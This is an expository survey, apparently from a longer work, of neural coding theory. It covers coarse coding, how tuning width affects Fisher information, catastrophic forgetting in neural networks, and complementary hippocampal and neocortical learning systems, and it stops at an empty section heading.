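Suppose a network must locate a dot on a square sheet to within one cell of a 30-by-30 grid. With one unit per cell, it needs 900 units. About 300 are enough if each unit responds to a larger area. These units form three coarse grids of about 100 cells each, with cells three times as wide and three times as high as the small ones. The second grid is shifted diagonally from the first by one small cell, and the third by two. The dot switches on one unit in each grid. Each of these units places the dot only within a block of nine small cells, but the three blocks have just one small cell in common.

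This scheme is a coarse code, in which each unit responds to a broad range of stimuli and neighboring stimuli share many units. Course slides from the University of Toronto use the same example and give a general formula for the reduction in units. If the coarse cells are r times as wide as the fine ones and the stimuli vary in k dimensions, a coarse code needs r^(k−1) times fewer units, which means there is no reduction in one dimension.

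Hinton and colleagues derived the rule for circular zones centered at random points. Each of n units switches on when the dot lies inside its zone, which has radius r. As the dot moves along a straight line, the code changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The number of positions the code distinguishes is therefore about twice the number of zones the line cuts. The line cuts every zone whose center lies within a distance r of it, and in k dimensions these centers fill a cylinder with a cross-section proportional to r^(k−1). Accuracy is therefore proportional to

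n·r^(k−1).

With 1,000 zones of radius 0.1 on a sheet one unit wide, a line across the sheet crosses about 400 edges, so the code changes every 0.0025 units on average, a fortieth of a zone's radius. If the 1,000 zones were small squares that did not overlap, the line would pass through only about 32 of them. Doubling the zones' radius doubles accuracy in two dimensions and multiplies it by 32 in six dimensions. Hinton and colleagues suggested that the large regions of the visual field to which some neurons in visual cortex respond might serve to pinpoint features, whereas the usual interpretation was that they helped the brain recognize a feature wherever it appeared.

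One dot on the 30-by-30 grid can be coded with even fewer units, 30 for the columns and 30 for the rows. But if two dots appear together, two column units and two row units switch on, and the code doesn't show which column goes with which row. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem. Units with zones in the plane avoid it because each responds to a combination of column and row.

The savings matter most when stimuli vary in many ways. In *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, Sullins (1985) considered a system with a separate cell for every combination of values, which would need a trillion cells to cover six dimensions with 100 steps each. Usually only a tiny fraction of the possible values have to be stored, and Sullins described coarse coding as one way to exploit this.

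### Where coarse coding fails

Coarse coding fails when many stimuli appear close together at once. Suppose each unit responds to any dot within a 10-centimeter stretch of a line, and there are dots at 0 and 4 centimeters. Adding a third dot at 2 centimeters doesn't change the code, because any 10-centimeter stretch that includes the new dot also includes at least one of the other two, so its unit is already on. If the dots were 12 centimeters apart, each would switch on different units.

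Large zones locate an isolated point accurately but cannot resolve points that are crowded together, which Hinton and colleagues called a "resolution/accuracy trade-off". As a rule of thumb, they recommended zones about as wide as the spacing between stimuli that are present together. Units that count the points in their zones can handle a few close neighbors, but not many. Some AI models that interpret images also confuse objects when several are present.

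The second limit comes from how the rest of the network uses the code. If the units' effects on the rest of the network add up, neighboring stimuli have similar effects because they activate mostly the same units. Coarse coding therefore works well if the right response to a stimulus is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbors. Hinton and colleagues thought this was nearly always true for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it stops being true limits how large the zones should be.

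Their calculation also assumes that units never make errors. In the example with 1,000 zones, about 31 units respond to each dot. The sets of units responding to two dots 0.0025 apart have an overlap of 0.98 and differ on average in a single unit. One unit responding by mistake or failing to respond can erase that difference. Neurons' responses to the same stimulus vary from one presentation to the next, so a theory of neural tuning has to include noise.

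### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of responses changes when a stimulus changes slightly. For a stimulus x and responses r, it is the average, over the possible responses, of

(∂ log p(r|x)/∂x)².

If unit i has tuning curve f_i(x) and all units have independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², Fisher information is the sum of the squared slopes of the tuning curves divided by that variance:

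J(x) = Σ f_i′(x)²/σ².

A unit contributes most to distinguishing similar stimuli on the steep flanks of its tuning curve and nothing at the peak, where a small change in the stimulus barely alters its response. If the neuron fires at random at a given average rate (Poisson firing), its contribution is the square of the curve's slope divided by the firing rate.

*The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) relates Fisher information, J, to discrimination. Two stimuli a small distance d apart produce outputs that differ by d√J standard deviations of the noise. If J is 4 per square degree, for example, orientations half a degree apart differ by one standard deviation, and the best possible observer can correctly tell which one was shown on 69% of trials. If an observer's estimates of the stimulus are right on average, their variance cannot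 be lower than 1/J.

### Width and the number of dimensions

In 1999 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski worked out how Fisher information depends on tuning width. The derivation is short if the tuning curves are Gaussian. Suppose stimuli vary in D dimensions, and the units' preferred stimuli are evenly distributed with density η. A unit that prefers stimulus c responds to x with average activity A·exp(−|x − c|²/2w²), where w is the tuning width. The squared slope along the first dimension is

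A²(x₁ − c₁)²/w⁴ · exp(−|x − c|²/w²).

If there are many units, the sum over them becomes η times an integral over c. Now measure all distances in multiples of w, by writing u = (x − c)/w. The squared slope then contributes a factor of 1/w², and the change of units in the integral contributes w^D. The result is

J = (ηA²/σ²)·w^(D−2)·∫ u₁² exp(−|u|²) du,

where the integral no longer depends on the width. Fisher information is therefore proportional to w^(D−2). Abbott and Dayan explain the exponent in the same way: the number of responding units grows as w^D, while each squared slope shrinks as 1/w². Zhang and Sejnowski showed that the rule does not depend on the exact shape of the tuning curves and that it survives some kinds of correlated noise.

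The table shows the effect of doubling the width. The smallest detectable difference is proportional to 1/√J, and the last column gives the corresponding change in accuracy for Hinton's zones.

| Dimensions | Responding units | Squared slope of each | Fisher information | Smallest detectable difference | Accuracy of Hinton's zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 1/4 | × 1/2 | × 1.41 | × 1 |
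| 2 | × 4 | × 1/4 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| 3 | × 8 | × 1/4 | × 2 | × 0.71 | × 4 |
| 6 | × 64 | × 1/4 | × 16 | × 0.25 | × 32 |

The two rules differ because Hinton's zones keep sharp edges however large they become. Suppose a unit's response falls from full strength to zero across an edge of thickness e. Only units with an edge at the stimulus help with fine discrimination, and their number is proportional to n·r^(D−1)·e. Each has a squared slope proportional to 1/e², so Fisher information is proportional to n·r^(D−1)/e. If the edge stays equally thin as the zone grows, Fisher information grows as r^(D−1), the same exponent as in Hinton's rule. Widening a bell-shaped curve stretches the whole curve, so e grows in proportion to r and the exponent falls to D − 2.

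When stimuli vary along three or more dimensions, broader tuning can therefore make similar stimuli easier to tell apart while also increasing the overlap between their representations, which favors generalization. This contradicts the simple form of the trade-off, in which more overlap always means worse discrimination.

The reason is that broader tuning also makes more units respond. In the two-stimulus example, both codes had length 1, so only the angle between them could change. Here the squared length of a code grows as w^D. For Gaussian tuning, two stimuli a distance d apart have overlap s = exp(−d²/4w²), so for close neighbors 1 − s is about d²/4w². The squared distance between two codes of equal length is twice the squared length times 1 − s, so it scales as w^(D−2), as before. Doubling the width in three dimensions doubles Fisher information but takes eight times as much activity.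 If total activity were fixed, only the factor of 1/w² would remain, so narrow tuning would separate close neighbors better in any number of dimensions, and the simple trade-off would return. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (2026) cites studies consistent with this, in which codes with very few active neurons carried the most information per spike.

The rule also assumes that the stimulus space is much larger than any tuning curve. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, removed this assumption and found that narrow tuning is best in one and two dimensions, while in three or more there is an optimal width. The tuning curves must also be wide enough for several units to respond to every stimulus, or the sum over units no longer behaves like a smooth integral.

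A unit can also have a different width in each dimension. Fisher information about the first dimension is then proportional to the product of all the other widths divided by w₁, the width in the first dimension. *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons* (2000) therefore recommends narrow tuning in the dimension the population must encode and broad tuning in the rest, but warns that extremely narrow tuning without enough overlap makes the code much worse. For example, units with narrow tuning for hue and broad tuning for position distinguish similar hues well and generalize across position, because they respond to each hue in much the same way over a wide area.

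### Small errors and large confusions

Fisher information measures only how well a code separates close neighbors, not how often an observer would mistake a stimulus for a very different one. The next table compares the two earlier codes for hues, which have tuning widths of 15 and 60 degrees but the same number of units and the same peak response. Each entry is the squared distance between the codes of two hues, divided by the largest squared distance the narrow code can reach.

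| Difference in hue | Width 15° | Width 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 30° | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 90° | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 180° | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The narrow code separates similar hues better, but the broad code separates opposite hues better because more units respond to each hue. In one dimension, therefore, there is a trade-off between discriminating similar stimuli and discriminating distant ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei likewise note that codes with equal Fisher information at every stimulus can differ in how well they separate distant stimuli. They compare the codes of successive stimuli to points along a curve. Folding the curve back on itself leaves its length and the Fisher information unchanged, but makes stimuli on opposite sides of the fold easy to confuse.

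Berens, Ecker and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited*, directly calculated the errors of the best possible observer for 100 model neurons tuned to orientation. The observer did better with broad tuning when it had only 10 milliseconds of activity, and with narrow tuning when it had long intervals. Fisher information was higher with narrow tuning whatever the interval. The width that maximized it shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, so only three neurons responded to each stimulus however large the population was. To distinguish two very different orientations, the observer had to work out which group of three was active against the background firing. Adding neurons did not help, so the error never fell to zero in a short interval.

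Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, found the width that best balances small errors against large ones. They modeled N neurons with Poisson firing and preferred stimuli spread around a circle. Most errors are small, with an average square proportional to w/N. Occasionally, however, no neuron fires, and the observer has to guess. This happens with probability exp(−κNw), where κNw is the expected number of spikes and κ depends on the peak firing rate and the time available. The average squared error is then about

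w/(αN) + (π²/3)·exp(−κNw),

where α also depends on the firing rate and the time. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows that, at the best width, the probability of silence is proportional to 1/N². The best width is therefore about 2·ln N/(κN), which shrinks more slowly than the 1/N that Fisher information recommends. The number of spikes per stimulus grows only with the logarithm of N, so going from a thousand neurons to a million adds about 14. Simulations with 64 to 2,048 neurons agreed with these predictions.

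Kim and colleagues found the same balance in a model of short-term memory, in which a patch of activity on a ring of neurons stores a position. A broad patch drifts away from its starting point, while a narrow one drifts less but sometimes collapses and forms again somewhere else.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, describe a similar choice between rare errors and small ones. A code can carry a lot of information about which stimulus was present without indicating which other stimuli resemble it. An observer using such a code seldom errs, but when it does, it may choose any other stimulus. Another code with the same amount of information may lead to more frequent errors, most of which confuse similar stimuli. These errors do less harm to a learner that generalizes, because it can apply much of what it knows about one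 stimulus to similar ones.

More complicated tuning curves increase precision but also the risk of large errors. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of their location, have periodic tuning: they respond at many regularly spaced places. In *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023) compared periodic tuning with single-peaked bell curves in simulations with 600 neurons. Codes with more Fisher information generally needed more time before large errors disappeared, particularly when stimuli varied in many dimensions or the neurons had background activity. In one comparison, the single-peaked code had the smaller average squared error for the first 30 milliseconds, although it had less Fisher information. Lenninger and colleagues suggest that the need for speed may explain why neurons in early visual areas mostly have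 a single peak.

Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2025), in *Random compressed coding with neurons*, found that irregular tuning can be very precise. In their model, irregular tuning curves reduced local errors but caused occasional large ones. When the curves were just smooth enough to balance the two kinds of error, accuracy improved exponentially with the number of neurons. Their analysis of recordings from monkey motor cortex pointed to a code of this kind.

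### Noise that neurons share

In *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, which appeared alongside Zhang and Sejnowski's paper, Pouget, Denève and colleagues (1999) argued that the common belief that sharper tuning is better rested on faulty analysis or unjustified assumptions about noise. Neurons often fluctuate together from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, and these correlations determine how much of the noise affects the readout. Pouget and colleagues concluded that one cannot tell in general whether narrow or wide tuning is better without knowing the correlations.

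Abbott and Dayan, in the same issue of the journal, calculated how much correlations can affect accuracy. Motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys had shown correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2, and other researchers had inferred that accuracy would stop improving beyond about 100 neurons. Accuracy does level off if the readout averages the neurons, because averaging does not remove noise they all share. But shared noise cancels out of a readout that discriminates between stimuli, as in the two-stimulus example. If every pair of neurons in a large population has a correlation of 0.2, Fisher information is 25% higher than with independent noise. If correlations are instead strong between neurons with similar tuning and fade with distance, information falls, dropping to about a third when neighbors have a correlation of 0.5.

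In both cases, information still grows with the number of neurons. It levels off if the noise shifts the whole pattern of activity exactly as a change in the stimulus would, because no readout can then distinguish the noise from a real change. If these shifts have variance ε, the variance of the best estimate is 1/J₀ + ε, where J₀ is the Fisher information without them. If ε is 1 and a change in tuning width raises J₀ from 10 to 20, the actual information rises only from 0.91 to 0.95, so tuning width hardly matters. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021) reports signatures of such noise in recordings.

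The assumption that tuning width can change while the noise stays the same is also doubtful for real circuits. Connections between neurons shape both their tuning and much of their shared noise, so changing those connections to sharpen tuning may also alter the noise correlations. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* still describes the effect of correlations as variable. They may raise, lower or not change a population's information, depending mainly on whether neurons that fluctuate together also have similar tuning.

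### Choosing what to optimize

The best tuning width also depends on whether a code should do well on average or in the worst case. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* (2026) examines retinal cells that respond to the direction of movement. In its simulations, narrow tuning gave the highest average sensitivity, while a broad range of widths, many of them close to those of real cells, gave good worst-case sensitivity, meaning sensitivity to the direction the population encodes least well. Real populations came closer to the optimum for worst-case sensitivity than for average sensitivity. A code may also need different precision for different stimuli. In the model of *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations* (2024), errors were smaller for more frequent stimuli.

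All these calculations measure how well an observer can recover or discriminate stimuli, so they share the bias toward discrimination that Shin describes. The width that is best for discriminating stimuli may be poor for learning about them.

Two stimuli one tuning width apart in a three-dimensional space have an overlap of 0.78. Doubling the width raises the overlap to 0.94, but it also roughly doubles the squared distance between the codes, so the stimuli become easier to tell apart. The broader code also makes earlier learning easier to overwrite. If a linear readout is trained to give +1 for the first stimulus and then −1 for the second, without returning to the first, its output for the first falls to −0.39 with the original width and to −0.82 with the doubled width.

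## Forgetting in neural networks and the case for two memory systems, 1989 to 2026

A network that learns many similar items one after another can lose nearly everything it learned first. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on 17 sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums that include a two, without going back to the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

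People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, participants learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "regal" for "dax", and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares these results with those of a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task. The participants still recalled more than half of the first list after they had stopped improving on the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it gave a single correct answer on the second, even though some of its input units indicated the list being tested.

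### How one new fact damages old ones

Suppose a network with a separate output unit for each answer has learned that 4 + 1 = 5 and now has to learn that 4 + 2 = 6. Both sums switch on the input units for 4, so they activate many of the same hidden units, which lie between input and output. The network therefore tends to answer 5 to the new sum at first. Training changes each connection from a hidden unit to an output unit in proportion to the output unit's error times the hidden unit's activity, so the active hidden units end up with weaker connections to the output unit for 5 and stronger ones to the output unit for 6.

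When 4 + 1 appears again, it activates many of those same hidden units, and their altered connections now push the output toward 6. Nothing corrects this error, because 4 + 1 is no longer in the training set. Training has also changed the connections from the input to the hidden units, so 4 + 1 now produces a slightly different code.

Small overlaps can do a lot of damage if there are many new items. Take a linear readout that gives +1 for one old item, and train it to give −1 for k new items together, changing the weights as little as possible. If every pair of codes overlaps by s, the output for the old item becomes

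1 − ks(1 + s)/(1 + (k − 1)s).

With an overlap of only 0.2, one new item lowers the old output from 1 to 0.76, while 17 new items lower it to 0.03. The damage would be smaller if the new items required a mixture of answers, because some of the weight changes would cancel.

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. The early studies counted an item as forgotten unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old items, and found that it could often relearn them very quickly. Later work found cases in which this relearning advantage had also disappeared.

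### Sharpening the code

French (1991) argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that overlap between codes causes the forgetting, so reducing the overlap should reduce the forgetting. French measured the overlap between two patterns as the smaller of their activities at each unit, averaged over all units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3, although their normalized dot product is 0.99. French's measure can fall because the units are less active, even if the normalized dot product stays the same.

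French's remedy, activation sharpening, adds a step to ordinary training. The algorithm finds the k most active hidden units and raises the activity A of each to A + α(1 − A). It lowers the activity of every other hidden unit to A − αA. With French's α of 0.2, an activity of 0.7 in one of the k most active units rises to 0.76, and an activity of 0.4 in one of the others falls to 0.32. The algorithm uses the differences between the old and new activities as errors, adjusts the connections from the input units to reduce them, and then trains the whole network as usual. Eventually each item strongly activates only a few hidden units. Since weight changes are proportional to activity, learning a new item then mostly alters the connections of the few units it strongly activates.

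French tested this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned 11 associations and then one more. French then counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original 11. The table gives averages over 20 runs, each stopped at 500 cycles.

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 330 |
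| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Sharpening two units worked best. If only one of eight units is active, there are just eight possible codes, too few for 11 items, while two active units allow 28. By French's measure, two randomly chosen pairs of fully active units overlap by about 0.06 on average, compared with 0.25 for two sets of four. But sharpening did not prevent forgetting. The network did very badly when French first tested it on the old association, though it relearned the association faster than it did without sharpening.

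French expected sharpening to worsen generalization, since fewer units contribute to each response, but did not measure the loss. A lookup table has no interference because its items share nothing, and for the same reason it cannot generalize. A fully distributed code generalizes but forgets, and French concluded that "you can't have it both ways". The 1999 review cites later studies in which sparse codes reduced interference but were worse at generalizing to new items and at discriminating overall.

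Too much generalization can destroy discrimination. Some networks learn to reproduce their inputs, and researchers treat an accurate copy as a sign that the network was trained on that pattern. In 1995 Noel and Amanda Sharkey pointed out that a network trained on enough patterns learns to copy any input. It then generalizes perfectly but can no longer distinguish old patterns from new ones, a failure they called catastrophic remembering.

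### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems that encode information differently, instead of looking for a compromise within a single network. Much of their evidence came from damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, and the areas around it. People with extensive damage there have great difficulty forming new memories of events and lose memories from the period before the injury, though much older ones seem to survive. In two experiments with rats, damage within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, but later damage did much less harm. Memories therefore seemed to depend less on the hippocampus over time, a process called consolidation.

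McClelland and colleagues used a network designed by David Rumelhart to explain why the brain would not store memories directly in its large outer sheet, the neocortex. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network has to switch on the right completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Each concept has its own input unit, so the inputs for robin and canary are no more alike than those for robin and oak. Eight hidden units provide a code for each concept. After 200 passes through the training examples, these codes separated plants from animals, and after 500 they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

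The codes for robin and canary came to overlap because the two birds require similar answers. This overlap helped the network generalize. After it learned that a sparrow is a bird, it gave the sparrow a similar code and correctly assigned it the properties that robins and canaries share.

McClelland and colleagues then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the other examples, the network learned much more slowly but with hardly any interference. In this interleaved training, each example changes the weights only a little, and changes that suit many examples add up while those that suit only a few tend to cancel.

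They saw a parallel in unpublished findings by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that highly repetitive movements made the responses of neurons in sensory cortex less diverse and led to a loss of control over the limb. Therapy with a mixture of exercises could correct this.

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus learns each event quickly, using sparse codes with little overlap. It later reactivates these codes, for instance during sleep, repeatedly exposing the neocortex to the event among other experiences. The neocortex changes its connections slightly each time, and its overlapping codes come to reflect what many events have in common. The idea of a fast hippocampal store goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, whose work Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) name as a source of the theory.

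The fast store has to perform two operations. The first, pattern separation, makes the codes of similar inputs less alike than the inputs. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that sparser activity has this effect. Suppose the inputs from two events to a large set of units have a correlation of 0.8, and only the most strongly driven units fire. If half the units fire for each event, about 80% of those active for one are also active for the other. If only 1% fire, the overlap falls to about 38%.

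Pattern completion is the recovery of a whole stored pattern from a partial or altered cue. McClelland and colleagues assume that storing an event strengthens the connections among the units active for it. If a cue activates enough of those units, the strengthened connections activate the rest, and pathways back to the neocortex then restore the original activity there. When the present situation differs slightly from a stored event, completion would recall the old event, while separation would store the situation as a new one.

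Researchers disagree about whether old memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus. Yassa and Reagh (2013) point out in *Competitive Trace Theory* that hippocampal damage affected old and recent memories equally in many rodent experiments. The patient H. M., whose case had first suggested that old memories survive such damage, could not describe any specific event involving either parent. However, E. P., another patient with profound amnesia, remembered places from long ago in great detail.

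Yassa and Reagh propose that only part of a memory becomes independent of the hippocampus. Each time a person recalls an event, the hippocampus adds a slightly different trace. The features these traces share grow stronger in the neocortex, while details that vary between them compete and fade. The person keeps general knowledge of what happened but loses some of the context that made the event distinct.

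### When consolidation should stop

Weinan Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that consolidation, the transfer of memories to the neocortex, can also make generalization worse. In their model, a hippocampal "notebook" stores experiences and replays them to a neocortical "student", which learns to predict one part of an experience from another. More replay improves generalization if the outcomes are fully predictable. If they are partly random, the student first learns the regularity and then starts to fit the noise in the stored examples. Consolidation should therefore stop before the harm from fitting noise outweighs the benefit of learning the regularity.

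The calculation for a single connection is simple. Suppose its ideal strength is w, but the stored examples suggest w + e, where e is a random error with mean zero and variance v. If replay moves the connection from zero by a fraction f of the way to w + e, its expected squared error is

(1 − f)²w² + f²v,

which is smallest at f = w²/(w² + v). Without noise, replay should continue to the end. If v equals w², it should stop halfway, where the error is half of what it would be with either full consolidation or none. If v is four times w², full consolidation gives four times as much error as no consolidation.

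On this theory, the hippocampus must keep the unpredictable parts of an experience indefinitely for the animal to remember them. Whether a memory still depends on the hippocampus would then depend on its predictability as well as its age, which might explain some of the disagreement between studies of amnesia.

Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, ask how the memory itself should change. They propose that consolidation is predictive forgetting, the gradual removal of details that do not help to predict what comes next. Their argument starts from a bound on the generalization gap Δ, the difference between a system's performance on its training examples and on new ones:

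Δ ≤ Õ(√((I(X; Z | Y) + C)/n)).

X is the original experience, Z the memory trace and Y the outcome to predict. I(X; Z | Y) is the information the trace carries about the experience beyond what the outcome already reveals. C is the information that the parameters of the encoder, the network that produces the trace, carry about the training data, and n is the number of examples. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A consolidation step replaces Z with a new trace Z′ such that

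I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y) and I(Y; Z′) ≥ I(Y; Z) − ε,

so it does not increase the irrelevant detail, and gives up at most a small amount ε of information about the outcome.

Suppose a trace holds 10 bits of information about a photograph, of which one specifies whether the animal is a cat or a dog and nine are irrelevant to that question. If consolidation keeps the relevant bit and only two of the others, the bound falls by 53% if C is zero, but by only 15% if C is 16 bits. The seven discarded bits could have helped to identify the particular photograph, so in this example tightening the bound makes identification harder. Fountas and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may keep such details.

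They argue that the brain should do this after the experience rather than during it, because an animal needs detailed perception to deal with its present situation and may not yet know which details will matter. In their model of the cortex, a small network repeatedly refines the stored trace without access to the original input. They trained this network and the readout on separate data, so that the refinement could not exploit the examples the readout had learned. According to the theory, small networks discard much of the detail anyway, while large ones have enough capacity to memorize it and so benefit more from later refinement.

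Reducing the upper limit on Δ does not guarantee that Δ shrinks, because Δ may already be far below that limit. Refining a trace without new input also cannot add information about the outcome. It can improve prediction only by making existing information easier to read out or by keeping the readout from fitting irrelevant detail. A detail that is useless for predicting one outcome may be essential for predicting another.

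### One network for rules and exceptions

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* examines whether a single network can learn a rule and memorize facts when it trains on both together. The inputs are random d-dimensional vectors x. A rule labels most training examples +1 or −1 according to the sign of the dot product of x with a fixed vector w*. The remaining fraction ε are "facts" with random labels. Nothing in the training data marks which examples are facts. The network's generalization error is the share of new examples for which its label differs from the rule's, and its memorization error is the share of trained facts it mislabels.

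A linear readout of the raw inputs faces an unavoidable conflict. If its weights match w* exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong, and fitting the facts pulls the weights away from w*. The conflict eases if a large set of fixed, nonlinear units first recodes the inputs. Let K(ρ) be the dot product of two codes when the inputs have similarity ρ. Random inputs with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so ρ is close to 0 for two different inputs and equals 1 when an input is compared with itself. Only two properties of the code then affect the errors:

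μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

The first measures how strongly the codes reflect slight similarities between inputs, which the readout needs for the rule. The second measures the part of each code that is specific to one input, which lets the readout store an exception with almost no effect on its other answers. This division is much like the code for apes that Hinton and colleagues described, in which one group of units represents the type and another the individual.

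For a readout trained with squared error, the best balance is

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The readout reproduces every fact and still generalizes as well as squared-error training allows with any code of this kind when the individual part makes up a particular share of a code's squared length. Leaving aside any component common to all codes, that share is 48% if 10% of the examples are facts, 59% if 20% are, and 84% if half are. If the individual part is smaller, the readout can generalize equally well only with a penalty on large weights, which prevents it from reproducing some facts. If the individual part is larger, the readout reproduces all the facts but learns the rule less well.

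With 10% facts and two rule examples per input dimension, the balanced readout gets 20.8% of new examples wrong. The best possible method, which does not have to memorize the facts, gets 20.1% wrong. The relative gap widens with more data. Once there is enough data, quadrupling the number of examples halves the readout's error but cuts the best method's error to a quarter. It is not known whether any network can memorize the facts and also improve at the faster rate.

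Learned features did better than fixed ones in the paper's test with photographs. The training set contained 6,144 pictures, of which 1,228 were automobiles with random labels and the rest were cats and dogs with correct labels. After training each network, the researchers froze its representation and fitted linear readouts with different penalties on large weights. With a two-layer network, some conflict remained between minimizing error on new pictures and perfectly recalling the automobiles' labels. With a four-layer network, the readout that did best on new cats and dogs also reproduced the label of every automobile, so there was no conflict.

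The networks had about the same number of trainable parameters, but the two-layer one first averaged over blocks of pixels, so depth was not the only difference. The test also measured recall using the exact car pictures from training, so it does not establish whether the network would remember a fact when shown the same car from another angle.

### Whether two stores are necessary

The rules-and-facts networks learned rules and exceptions together, over hundreds of passes through the data. This shows that one network can store both, but McClelland and colleagues were concerned with the speed of learning and the order of experiences. An animal may have only one chance to learn from an event, and it cannot relive all its other experiences at the same time.

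In the two-stimulus example, learning B after A disturbs the output for A because the weights change along b, the code for B. A change along b − sa would leave that output unchanged, but calculating this direction requires a, the code for A. The system therefore needs some information about A's code to learn B without disturbing A, unless the codes are orthogonal or the two items happen to require compatible answers. It does not necessarily need a second store holding a complete memory of A.

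In 1995 Anthony Robins introduced a way to rehearse what a network had learned without keeping any of the old examples. Robins fed random inputs through the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs, called pseudopatterns, with the new items during further training. The pseudopatterns approximate what the network has already learned. They greatly reduced forgetting, although rehearsing the real examples worked better. Two research groups later built systems of two networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage, that exchange pseudopatterns. These systems forgot gradually.

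Prior knowledge can also protect a single network from forgetting. McRae and Hetherington trained networks on random samples from a highly structured domain before testing them on new items, and catastrophic interference disappeared. A new item that fits the structure requires only small weight changes. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* reports that a standard network learned new tasks faster, and disrupted old ones less, as it mastered more tasks. These results do not cover the hardest case, in which similar inputs require unrelated answers and earlier learning does not help.

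Some methods change the code instead. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, French used a separate network to learn a prototype for each required output. His method made the main network's code for each new item resemble the prototype for its output, and differ from the preceding item's code when the two items required different outputs. The resulting codes were distributed and well separated, and forgetting decreased significantly. This method still used a second network, but that network did not store individual events.

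Animals with a hippocampus still seem to forget abruptly in some kinds of learning. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, as if they had kept nothing from their original training. Other rats were first trained with food sometimes arriving after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. When the experimenters later used one interval at a time, these rats switched rapidly between them.

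## Distinct and overlapping memory codes in the hippocampus, 2004 to 2026

The theory of complementary learning systems predicts that the hippocampus stores similar events in codes with little overlap. Researchers could hardly test this before about 2004, because most recordings of single hippocampal neurons in moving animals came from CA1, the last main stage of the circuit. Recordings from earlier stages have since shown that some regions amplify small differences between places while others reduce them. The evidence from people is less direct, and one prominent researcher has argued that the human hippocampus does not store similar events in distinct codes.

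### The circuit and what theory predicts

Signals from the rest of the cortex reach the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex. In the rat, they pass to about a million granule cells in the dentate gyrus, then to about 300,000 cells in CA3, and from there to CA1, which sends output back to the cortex. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) reports that a single CA3 cell receives about 46 strong connections from granule cells, 3,600 connections directly from the entorhinal cortex, and 12,000 from other CA3 cells.

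In 1971 David Marr proposed that connections among the cells of one layer could help the hippocampus recover a whole memory from part of it. Later theorists assigned this process, called pattern completion, to CA3. They assigned pattern separation to the dentate gyrus, borrowing from Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, in which a very large layer of sparsely active cells gives similar inputs distinct codes.

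According to Rolls, CA3 stores a pattern by strengthening each connection in proportion to the product of the two cells' activity. The number of patterns it can store and retrieve is roughly

kC/(a·ln(1/a)),

where C is the number of connections each cell receives from other CA3 cells, a is the coding level, and k is between 0.2 and 0.3. With 12,000 connections and a coding level of 2%, Rolls estimates a capacity of about 36,000 memories. At 10%, the same formula gives about 12,000. Retrieving one memory from a fragment also requires that the stored patterns differ enough for the fragment to fit only one of them. In this theory, then, separation makes completion possible.

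### Changing a room by degrees

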